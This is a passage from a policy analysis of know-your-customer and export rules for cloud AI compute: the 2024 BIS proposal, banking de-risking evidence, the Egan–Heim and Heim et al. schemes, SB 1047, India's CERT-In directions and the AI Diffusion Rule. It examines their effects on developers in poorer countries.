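For the reports on training runs, Voci suggested a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months, which a provider could check from its own records. Without a time limit, a customer could gradually cross the threshold through work that had nothing to do with training. But a limit would also have let slower training runs go unreported. The five-month run on 20,000 H100s described earlier, for example, would perform only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in any three months. Voci also wanted to exclude fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose.

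### What became of the proposal

At the end of 2024, BIS still planned to complete the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) listed it among the rules that had reached the final stage. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). That order was the basis for the reports on training runs and for the requirement that foreign resellers check their customers.

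The 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, which provides the authority for identity checks by American providers and for special measures, appears to remain in force. In March 2026, the White House extended the national emergency over foreign hacking on which both this order and Executive Order 14110 relied. Its notice listed Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken to deal with the emergency and marked only Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

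BIS nevertheless seems to have stopped work on the rule. It was missing from the list of BIS's main rules in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers November 2025 to October 2026. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the trade rules in the department's latest agenda and did not mention the proposal among the planned, completed or withdrawn rules.

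As of late 2026, BIS appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the proposal. A proposed rule has no legal force, so no foreign developer has had to pass an identity check or faced a country-wide ban because of it. BIS could still finalise the identity checks and country-wide bans under the 2021 order, but it would need a new legal basis for the reports on training runs. It might be able to keep some of the checks on resellers' customers, because the order also covers "sub-lessees" of cloud services. Under the proposal's timetable, providers would have up to a year to comply after a final rule.

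## What identity checks in banking did to customers in poorer countries

The 2024 proposal never took effect, so there are no figures on how many foreign customers cloud companies would have refused. The nearest evidence comes from banks, which have run similar checks for more than twenty years. The law firm Steptoe noted that the proposed Customer Identification Program resembled the one that US anti-money-laundering rules require of certain financial institutions. The proposal would also have required cloud companies to record how customers pay for their accounts and which IP addresses they use, which the banking rules don't require.

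Banks also turn some customers away, a practice called de-risking. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards against money laundering, defines it as ending or restricting relationships with clients, or whole categories of clients, "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". Typically, a bank closes all accounts of a certain type, such as those of money transfer companies, because checking them costs more than the bank earns from them. The World Bank (2015) reported that some banks appeared to be cutting off entire classes of customers because of their country or the type of service involved.

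### When it pays to refuse a customer

A provider that cares only about profit refuses a customer when

M < C + p × F

Here M is the margin the provider expects to earn from the customer, C is the cost of checking the customer, p is the probability that serving the customer leads to a punishable violation, and F is the penalty.

The table below applies this condition to four rentals. It assumes a margin of 30 per cent, a price of $3 per H100-hour and the proposal's maximum civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $40 check is the 20-minute one that BIS expected. The costs of the two larger checks are guesses.

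| Rental | Price | Margin | Cost of check | Fine | Refusing pays if the chance of a fine is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10-a-month server for a year | $120 | $36 | $40 | $250,000 | Refusing pays even at zero |
| 8 H100s for a day | $576 | $173 | $40 | $250,000 | 0.05% |
| 64 H100s for 30 days | $138,240 | $41,472 | $1,000 | $276,480 | 15% |
| Large GPU contract | $5 million | $1.5 million | $20,000 | $10 million | 15% |

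The provider loses money on the small server even if the customer is certain to be honest. It would accept the customer who wants eight H100s for a day only if it expected fewer than about one in 1,900 such customers to lead to a fine. If an employee took two hours to assess that customer's documents, the check would cost $240 and wipe out the margin. The two larger rentals are worth keeping unless the provider is seriously suspicious, because the check costs little by comparison and the fine grows only in proportion to the price. A Nairobi start-up that wants 64 H100s is therefore much less likely to be refused than a Nairobi student who wants eight for a day.

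Some costs are fixed for each country, however many customers the provider has there. The provider has to learn how to use the country's company register and recognize its identity documents, and may need staff who read the language. If this costs $50,000 a year and the average customer there brings in $500 after subtracting the cost of the individual check and the risk of a fine, the provider needs 100 customers to break even. A small country can have too few customers to cover the fixed cost, even if each one would be worth serving on their own.

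### Banks that lost their correspondents

Most of the evidence concerns banks that are customers of other banks. A correspondent bank holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments for it. A Kenyan bank, for example, generally needs a correspondent to send dollars abroad. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2017), an international body of financial regulators, cited a British study that put the cost of taking on a client bank at £2,300 to £3,300, depending on risk, plus £1,400 to £2,000 a year. Correspondents tend to charge by volume, so a client that sends few payments may not cover these costs.

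The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) used survey responses from 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller banks. About half of the authorities, slightly more of the smaller banks and three-quarters of the large banks reported a decline in correspondent banking relationships. The Caribbean seemed to be the worst affected region. Among the large banks, 19 cited concerns about money laundering or terrorist financing as a reason for withdrawing, 16 cited lack of profit, and 13 cited the cost or difficulty of checking their clients' own customers.

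Fear of penalties seems to have made banks more cautious than the rules required. One respondent said banks were supposed to weigh risks but "what we have is a fear based approach". Some large banks worried about being the last in a country and left because others had left. In one small financial centre, US authorities named a single bank as a money-laundering concern. Other banks there then lost correspondent banks too, although they had no dealings with the named bank.

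In the World Bank's survey, 54 per cent of the smaller banks said they had found a replacement or another arrangement, and 6 per cent said they could not. Some that found one had to pay much more. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cautioned that the banks' answers were too inconsistent to show the net effect.

The FSB's survey of 345 banks in 48 jurisdictions gives a better idea of which countries were most affected. Between January 2011 and June 2016, the number of surveyed banks serving the 55 economies with a GDP below $10 billion fell by an average of 29 per cent, to about four per economy, compared with a fall of 3 per cent for the 15 largest economies. The FSB thought that small economies might bring in too little business to cover the fixed costs of a relationship.

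Lack of information may have mattered as well. The 20 jurisdictions that the FATF had never assessed lost 43 per cent of their correspondents. The 20 whose known weaknesses it was monitoring in 2011 lost 12 per cent, less than the worldwide average of 18 per cent. Many of the unassessed jurisdictions were probably small markets, so the survey can't separate the effect of missing information from that of market size.

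However, identity checks were only one cause. The FSB asked 43 correspondent banks, none of them American or Swiss, why they had ended relationships, and let them give several reasons for each. The banks cited business strategy in about 41 per cent of cases. They cited lack of profit in about 22 per cent, and concerns about money laundering, sanctions, compliance or reputation in about the same share. Only 7 per cent involved clients that brought in too little business to justify the required checks, although some of the banks that cited profit may have been considering the cost of checks.

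### Regional figures up to 2022

The longest data series comes from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI, 2023), a group of central banks that meets at the Bank for International Settlements. The committee counts "active correspondents", which are banks that send or receive messages over SWIFT, the main network for international payment instructions. It counts a bank once for each pair of countries the bank connects.

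| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Average number of countries with direct links, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47.1% | 12.7 |
| Oceania | −37.8% | 21.2 |
| Africa | −34.2% | 24.1 |
| Europe, except Eastern Europe | −34.2% | 83.4 |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | 63.3 |
| Asia | −29.9% | 42.9 |
| North America | −19.4% | 81.8 |

In these figures, rich regions lost links as well as poor ones. Africa lost the same share as the richer part of Europe, and West Africa lost less than Western Europe. But the FSB attributed much of Europe's decline to bank mergers and shared European payment systems, which make separate relationships less necessary. Europe also had far more links to begin with, and a country with direct links to 83 others can lose a few without much trouble, while one with 13 may have no good substitute for those it loses. Small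 island economies lost the most, with falls of 63 per cent in Melanesia and 52 per cent in the Caribbean.

Payments can continue after a bank loses a correspondent. The Bank for International Settlements reported that the value of payments through correspondent networks grew by about 5 per cent in 2019, and their number by about 4 per cent, while the number of correspondents fell. Some payments probably took longer routes through more banks. A quarter of the banks in the FSB's survey had rerouted payments through different countries since 2011. A cloud customer whose provider leaves the country might similarly buy the same capacity through a chain of resellers, at a higher price.

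The CPMI ended its yearly review with the 2022 data, but the problem has continued in at least one region. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* described the number of correspondents serving Pacific banks as "unsustainably low".

### Capital flows after grey-listing

The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering and have agreed to fix them. The list doesn't restrict any transaction, so researchers can use it to measure how banks and investors react when they merely learn that a country is risky.

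*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. It uses quarterly data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Grey-listed countries may lose investment for other reasons, such as a recession, so Kida and Paetzold used a statistical method called lasso to select which of 2,842 variables, such as exchange rates and American interest rates, to account for.

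That estimate rests on few cases. The main analysis included only 28 grey-listed countries because of missing data, and the quarters around a listing made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations. The estimate also depended on the length of the period counted as the event. It fell to 4.8 per cent when that period was shortened from three quarters on either side of the announcement to one. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

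*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. That is at most about a third of the earlier figure. The study covered 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of it after leaving the list. Inflows also dropped suddenly when the FATF published its decision, even though banks could often see it coming. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because many banks use automated systems that change a country's risk rating only after the official announcement.

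Neither study isolates the effect of identity checks, because capital inflows also include investors' decisions to buy shares or build factories. But both suggest that a warning about a country can reduce access for honest customers there without a legal ban. The FATF put Kenya on the grey list in February 2024. If cloud companies used the same country ratings as banks, the Nairobi start-up could face extra checks because of weaknesses in Kenya's financial controls unrelated to computing.

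### Websites that block whole countries

Geoblocking, in which a website refuses visitors from particular countries, is the closest measured case to cloud services. In *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) tried to open about 8,000 of the world's 10,000 most popular websites through home internet connections in 177 countries. Counting only error pages that clearly resulted from the visitor's location, they found that 100 sites blocked at least one country. The median country lost access to three sites, while Syria lost 71, Iran 67, and Cuba and Sudan 66 each. Nigeria lost 11, the same number as China.

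US sanctions probably explain most of this pattern, and Google's interpretation of them made a large difference. About 41 per cent of the sites on Google's App Engine, a service for running web applications, were unavailable in at least one country, because Google itself blocked sanctioned countries. The figure was 3.1 per cent for sites using Cloudflare and 1.4 per cent for those using Amazon's CloudFront, two services that deliver web pages from servers near the visitor. Sudan was still about as widely blocked as Cuba, although the US had lifted most of its economic sanctions on Sudan, but not all export controls, a year before the study came out.

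Among countries not under sanctions, poorer ones were blocked only slightly more often. In a second sample, drawn from the million most popular sites, 17 sites blocked Nigeria, 17 blocked Brazil and 16 blocked Romania.

Some companies block a country simply because blocking it is cheap. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018), drawing partly on online discussions, found that fraud, hacking and the cost of serving some regions were prominent reasons for blocking. Rich countries can be blocked too. McDonald and colleagues noted that several major American news sites blocked all of Europe when the EU's privacy law took effect in May 2018, presumably because European readers earned them too little to justify the cost of complying.

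The comparison with cloud customers is loose because the study tested whether people could visit websites rather than open cloud accounts, and a visitor is usually worth far less to a company than a paying customer. The figures are also old, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurements on the same scale.

### How far cloud companies resemble banks

The comparison with banks works best for small accounts. In both industries, a check costs roughly the same however little the customer spends, and a company can be penalised for accepting the wrong customer but not for turning away an honest one. Cloud providers would also have faced similar uncertainty about the rules. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the Commerce Department could have found a provider's customer identification programme (CIP) inadequate even if it met every specific requirement, because the programme also had to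 suit the provider's particular risks.

Resellers would have been in a similar position to small banks and money transfer companies, whose own customers the larger bank can't easily see. In the FSB's survey, banks were at least 70 per cent more likely to report dropping most of their money transfer clients than most of their clients of any other high-risk type. Large banks told the World Bank that they had no explicit legal duty to check their clients' customers but sometimes thought it prudent. The 2024 proposal would have gone further by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. A small reseller in Nairobi would therefore have been at greater risk of being dropped than a start-up buying directly.

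The comparison is much weaker for large training contracts. A provider has relatively few, each earns enough to pay for a careful check, and staff can talk to the customer before signing. A correspondent bank, by contrast, may process thousands of small payments for people it has never met. The largest bank penalties have also been far greater than the fines in the proposal. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions.

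Competition should also protect cloud customers better than it protects banks that need to make dollar payments. Those banks have few alternatives to the large banks that clear such payments, and the FSB found that Asian banks had not replaced the lost dollar and euro accounts in any significant number. A developer refused by an American cloud company could try a European or Chinese one.

This protection weakens when chips are scarce, because a provider that refuses the Nairobi start-up can soon rent the same 64 H100s to someone else. If the chips stand idle for only two days, refusing costs the provider about $9,200 in lost rent, instead of a month's margin of about $41,000. Refusing then makes financial sense once the chance of a fine reaches about 3 per cent, rather than 15 per cent. A shortage could therefore lead providers to turn away even fairly large customers from countries they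 don't know well.

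## Schemes that check every customer, domestic and foreign

Under the 2024 proposal, cloud providers would have checked only foreign customers, however little they rented. A government could instead require checks on customers of any nationality, but only once they use a very large amount of compute. Two researchers proposed this for the United States in 2023, and California's legislature passed a version of it in 2024. In 2022, India ordered cloud providers to identify all their customers, large and small.

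### A check that begins at the scale of GPT-4

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted the US government to require checks on customers who use enough compute to train a "frontier" model, a highly capable general-purpose model that could have dangerous abilities. They suggested starting at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They estimated that this training cost about $50 million and expected the scheme to cover only a handful of models at first.

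By common estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 240 times the compute used in the $175,000 run described earlier, and a fifth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in Executive Order 14110. At the same working speed, the Nairobi start-up with 64 H100s would need about 25 years to match GPT-4's training compute.

Egan and Heim had practical reasons for leaving small customers out. Monitoring everyone who trains a model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. Customers who spend tens of millions of dollars can afford the paperwork, and they usually negotiate with a provider's sales staff, so the provider can check them before signing. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some smaller specialised models also raise concerns, for example about chemical and biological weapons.

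The provider would convert the chip-hours it already records for billing into FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far more or far less compute than the threshold.

That may not hold for a national laboratory or a large university. With 1,000 H100s in constant use, it would pass 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 19 months, even if it trained dozens of small models and no large one. Whether it reached the threshold would therefore depend largely on the period over which the provider added up the hours. Egan and Heim also noted that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, so a developer could reach the threshold with a model that took only a quarter as much compute to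 train as GPT-4.

The government would review the threshold regularly. It might raise the threshold if society became better at managing the risks, or lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. A lower threshold would cover more latecomer developers.

### What the largest customers would have to show

A company above the threshold would provide proof of incorporation, its articles of association, a tax number if it has one, and the names of its directors, board members and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would also collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers, the last of which BIS later left out of its own proposal. Egan and Heim thought customers would have most of this information ready because banks already ask for it. That is plausible for a company that can spend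 $50 million on training.

The customer would also explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for. The provider would check the company's details against government registers and watch for patterns of use that didn't fit the stated purpose.

Providers would report only "high-risk" customers to the government, and nationality matters again at this stage. The suggested warning signs include owners based in a "country of concern", directors who currently work with research institutions there, and internet addresses or large data transfers linked to such a country. A laboratory in Kuala Lumpur could pass the identity check and still be reported because one of its directors also held a post at a Chinese university. A report would not automatically mean refusal. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and wanted a licence requirement only for organisations on the Entity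 List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

Another suggested sign is that the customer is from a country on the FATF's blacklist, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Being from a country on the longer grey list, to which the FATF added Kenya in 2024, would not have counted.

Egan and Heim also suggested combining their scheme with President Trump's 2021 order on foreign hackers. Providers would run light checks "across the board" and thorough ones on the largest users. The Nairobi start-up would then face an identity check after all, though probably a simpler one.

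### Finding the large users

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded the idea into a system of oversight. Cloud providers would protect AI models from theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what customers tell them, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper also proposed identity checks on large domestic users, because American developers could produce dangerous models too.

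Heim and colleagues were more optimistic than BSA, the software industry association, about whether a provider can tell what a customer is doing. Large training runs tend to use thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. In research on more than 3,000 computing jobs, software that looked at such patterns could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. But most such research used jobs the researchers ran themselves, which are more uniform than real customers' jobs. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested asking customers to declare what they were running and investigating unclear cases.

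Heim and colleagues thought developers would struggle to avoid the checks by splitting a training run among several providers, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a developer training the next one would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. That reasoning holds for a run ten times the threshold, but a run only 50 per cent above it could be split between two providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warned in 2026 that a customer refused by one provider could spread its work across several providers or jurisdictions.

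Both of Heim's papers therefore proposed that providers share information about customers. Sharing would make evasion harder, but if one provider wrongly flagged a developer, others might refuse it too.

Later proposals have mostly made the idea stricter or extended it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to deny compute above the threshold to anyone they had not verified, and the checks could form part of a licensing system or a pause in AI development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that providers report each customer's total compute to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. If such reports covered every customer, they would include latecomers far from the frontier. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies a lighter identity check to customers who send requests to a finished model over the internet and may not train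 anything.

### Getting other countries to join

To keep customers from moving to unregulated providers abroad, Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt similar checks. Washington would begin with countries that have many data centres, particularly Japan and those in Europe. They said Europe had about a quarter of the world's total. They discussed the likely positions of the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, but not those of any developing country. In the longer term, they wanted an international body like the FATF to align standards and share information about risks.

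They preferred persuasion but noted that the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries and companies that did not cooperate. Heim and colleagues took this further with a "club approach", in which a country's access to advanced chips would depend on its adopting the oversight rules. They warned that this approach could damage the American chip industry and said it needed more study.

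Membership of the club could matter more to latecomers than the checks themselves. The Nairobi start-up would be far below any threshold, but if Kenya had not joined, local data centres might be unable to buy the chips the start-up wanted to rent. Poorer governments often lack the trained officials needed to write and enforce the rules. Heim and colleagues did suggest working with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and linking participation to funding from global and regional banks.

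They also suggested that providers could report customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments, which would then share some information with the US government. A German company might prefer that to having an American agency hold its records. They proposed these agreements for close allies, so a Kenyan company might not have that option.

### California's SB 1047

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) mainly concerned developers of very large models, but one section covered companies that operate computing clusters. An analysis for the California State Assembly described that section's requirements as "know your customer" rules. They made no distinction between American and foreign customers.

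The duties applied only to clusters that met the speed condition in Executive Order 14110, which takes about 100,000 H100s. An operator had to check a customer whose compute would be enough to train a "covered model", generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A run of exactly 10²⁶ operations meets the cost condition at $3 per H100-hour, but would no longer meet it if the price fell below about $1.44.

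The definition also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A cautious operator might therefore have started checking customers at that level of compute, which is still about 360 times what the $175,000 run used.

The operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, means of payment, email address, telephone number and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute. It would also have had to record the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the service, keep records for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request.

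These questions were less intrusive than those in Egan and Heim's scheme. Under the bill, operators did not have to identify a company's owners, and they could accept a corporate customer's company contact details instead of an individual's name. The fines were also lower than in the 2024 federal proposal, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

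Operators would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down everything a customer was using to train or run models. The bill did not specify when they had to do so, so a developer in the middle of a $200 million run would have depended heavily on the terms of its rental contract.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Lowering the threshold to meet this objection would have extended the checks to more latecomers.

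*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which Newsom signed a year later, has no customer checks. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, protection for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, but its safety duties fall on developers. It also drops the shutdown requirement, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* listed among the old bill's most controversial provisions. That list did not include the identity checks.

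### India's rule for every cloud customer

India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the government agency that handles cyberattacks. On 28 April 2022, it directed data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers to keep detailed customer records (CERT-In, 2022). A virtual private server is a share of a physical machine that a customer can use as if it were a separate computer. The directions also covered virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location by sending internet traffic through another server.

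Providers must record a customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates and purpose of the rental, and the customer's "ownership pattern". They must also record the internet addresses assigned to the customer, the email and internet addresses used to register, and the time of registration. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. There is no minimum rental size, so the requirement applies to a student in Chennai who rents one GPU for an hour as well as to a company that rents thousands.

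The Indian law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan pointed out in *Analyzing the new CERT-In Directions* that the directions did not specify how to validate a customer's details or whether they applied to providers outside India. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, found it unclear whether providers had to keep the information themselves or register it with CERT-In. According to the Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, CERT-In could order companies to hand over information or take other action.

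Companies objected strongly, especially VPN providers, which sold anonymity. SFLC.in's *Comments on New CERT-In Direction* noted that many of these providers kept no logs of what their customers did and didn't collect the details CERT-In wanted. In June 2022, ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN announced they would remove their servers from India. They could still give customers an Indian internet address by using servers in other countries.

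Barik reported in *CERT-In's new cybersecurity norms* that CERT-In was considering an exemption for VPNs that companies provide to their own staff. In a notice of 27 June, CERT-In (2022) gave small firms more time to comply and postponed the duty to validate names, addresses and contact numbers until 25 September 2022.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google continued to run data centres in India, probably because the market was large and they already needed billing details from most customers. This suggests that a developer renting GPUs in a large market is unlikely to lose its provider merely because the government requires identity records.

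The penalties also gave Indian providers less reason to turn customers away than the 2024 American proposal would have. Inc42's *What Do India's New VPN Guidelines Mean For VPN Service Providers* put them at up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (then about $1,300), or both. Under the earlier assumptions, a provider that considered only the fine would refuse a customer who wanted eight H100s for a day if the chance of a penalty were above about 10 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent under the American proposal. The risk of prison could make managers more cautious, and ISAS (2022), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, noted that companies could also face closure.

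There seem to be no published figures on how many customers Indian providers have refused. Such figures would be useful because India has adopted know-your-customer rules for cloud providers, which the United States has only proposed.

### Equal rules and unequal burdens

| | 2024 US proposal | Egan and Heim | SB 1047 | CERT-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign | All | All | All |
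| Where checks begin | Any account | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Generally 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Any account |
| Information on owners | Names and contact details | Names, home addresses, identification numbers | None | "Ownership pattern" |
| Nairobi start-up renting 64 H100s | Checked | Not checked | Not checked | Checked if it rents in India |

The size threshold exempts the start-up, and equal treatment adds little. A rule that covered only foreigners but started at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would also exempt it, while India's rule applies to domestic and foreign customers alike and still requires a check.

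Equal treatment does have other advantages for foreign customers. Hackers could no longer avoid the checks by posing as Americans, so honest foreigners would bear a smaller share of the burden. If American start-ups had to pass the same checks, providers would have more reason to make them quick, and Congress would hear more complaints about slow ones.

The same questions are harder to answer in some countries than in others. Heim and colleagues pointed out that countries differ widely in how they identify people and register businesses, and that India has more advanced identity checks than most. More than a billion people there have a digital identity number, and anyone can look up a company in a national register. An Indian provider can therefore verify the identity of a customer from Bengaluru much more easily than that of one from Nairobi or Kinshasa. An identity rule that works in India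 could be much more burdensome in a poorer country.

Heim and colleagues also recognised that more requirements could keep smaller companies out of the market and strengthen the largest cloud providers. A high compute threshold limits this problem, but they thought smaller amounts might also be worth monitoring, for instance to spot worrying trends among customers from particular regions. Latecomers in those regions could then face scrutiny because of their location, even though their models are small.

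Privacy is the other main objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites ITIF's view that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with other rules, such as privacy laws. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) pointed out the contradiction in requiring services designed for anonymity to store personal data. India had no general data protection law at the time.

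Egan and Heim replied that their scheme would use billing records, such as the type of chip and the number of hours, and that providers would not need to see a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues added that privacy laws mainly protect individuals, whereas frontier developers are companies. This reply addresses worries about trade secrets well, but worries about identity records less well, because a company director's home address is still personal data. A scheme with a high threshold would affect few people. The reply hardly applies in India, where the records cover every customer, including individuals.

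Foreign customers have a further reason to worry about American checks, even if Americans face the same ones. Heim and colleagues noted that in 2022 the US government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. American law protects foreigners abroad from such surveillance much less than it protects Americans, so the same records could put a Kenyan founder at more risk than a Californian one.

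## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and its tiers of countries

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, resembled the "club approach" of Heim and colleagues, because a country's access to chips depended on how far the US government trusted its safeguards. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. BIS dropped it two days before that date.

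### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

Before the AI Diffusion Rule, a company needed a licence to send advanced chips to China and some other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, but not to India, Kenya or Poland. The rule required a licence for every country, with exceptions. It mainly covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, less than a third of an H100's.

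BIS argued that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and that only a worldwide requirement would let it examine every risky sale. It also wanted the large clusters that train the most advanced models to be in countries where chips were unlikely to be diverted or misused. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, described the aim as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

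The rule favoured 18 allies: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The conditions included a headquarters test that covered parent companies, so a laboratory in Paris with an Indian parent could not use this exception.

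BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, including China. All remaining countries formed a middle group, often called "tier two", in which companies could buy chips up to set limits.

### The limits for the middle group

| Limit | Aggregate TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
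| National ceiling, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National ceiling with security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | Up to 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its ceiling, and then refuse them. The ceiling covered three years in total and excluded chips exported before 2025. It could rise by up to 100 per cent if the country's government gave the US government suitable assurances about protecting the chips.

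The ceiling was the same for every country, large or small. It came to one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg. Most poor countries would not have come near it, since 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier. In India, by contrast, Yotta's two planned orders of 16,000 H100s each would have used almost two-thirds of the ceiling if all the chips had arrived after 2024. A smaller Indian cloud company that applied later could have found that the ceiling had already been reached.

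The exception for small orders was fairly generous. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national ceiling. Running for a year at the working speed assumed earlier, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. However, the exception applied only if the seller shipped directly to the owner, not through a distributor, which could have excluded a small data centre in Nairobi that bought its equipment from a regional dealer.

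Larger buyers had to submit a purchase order with their licence application, although the order could be conditional on the licence being approved. BIS expected the whole rule to add only 800 submissions of all kinds.

### Approved data-centre operators

A company could avoid individual licences by becoming a "validated end user", an approved operator that met strict security standards. For example, its server rooms could not have windows, and it needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Every year, an accredited outside assessor had to confirm that it met the main cybersecurity standards. It also had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies.

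The rule created two kinds of approval. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for one of them, universal status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

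These percentages suited the largest cloud companies. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in Kenya, more than Kenya's national ceiling, while a specialist GPU cloud with 20,000 chips could have placed only 1,400. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that approved operators' chips did not count towards national ceilings. An American company could therefore have kept expanding in a country after local competitors had run out of permitted chips.

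National status was open to companies based anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, but a company needed separate approval for each country. An approved company could initially own the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a country, rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to stay about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. Approval could also depend on an agreement between that country's government and the United States.

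National operators had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when they applied, and a list of current customers every six months. Universal operators did not have to provide these lists. The US government would normally receive the Nairobi start-up's name if it rented its 64 H100s from an approved Kenyan company, but not if it rented them from Microsoft under universal status. The rule therefore required more information about customers from the operators most likely to serve local developers.

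### What a middle-group developer could rent

The rule did not change BIS's view that renting out a chip is not an export. The start-up could have rented 64 H100s in Virginia, Frankfurt or Nairobi and trained its Swahili model without a licence. The limits on chip imports could still have affected the start-up by raising prices or lengthening queues at local providers. That would have mattered most to developers who had to keep medical or government data in their own country.

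The rule restricted renting compute only for training closed models with at least 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would cost about $208 million at the price and speed assumed earlier. The choice of provider would have made a large difference to a Kenyan company that wanted to train such a model.

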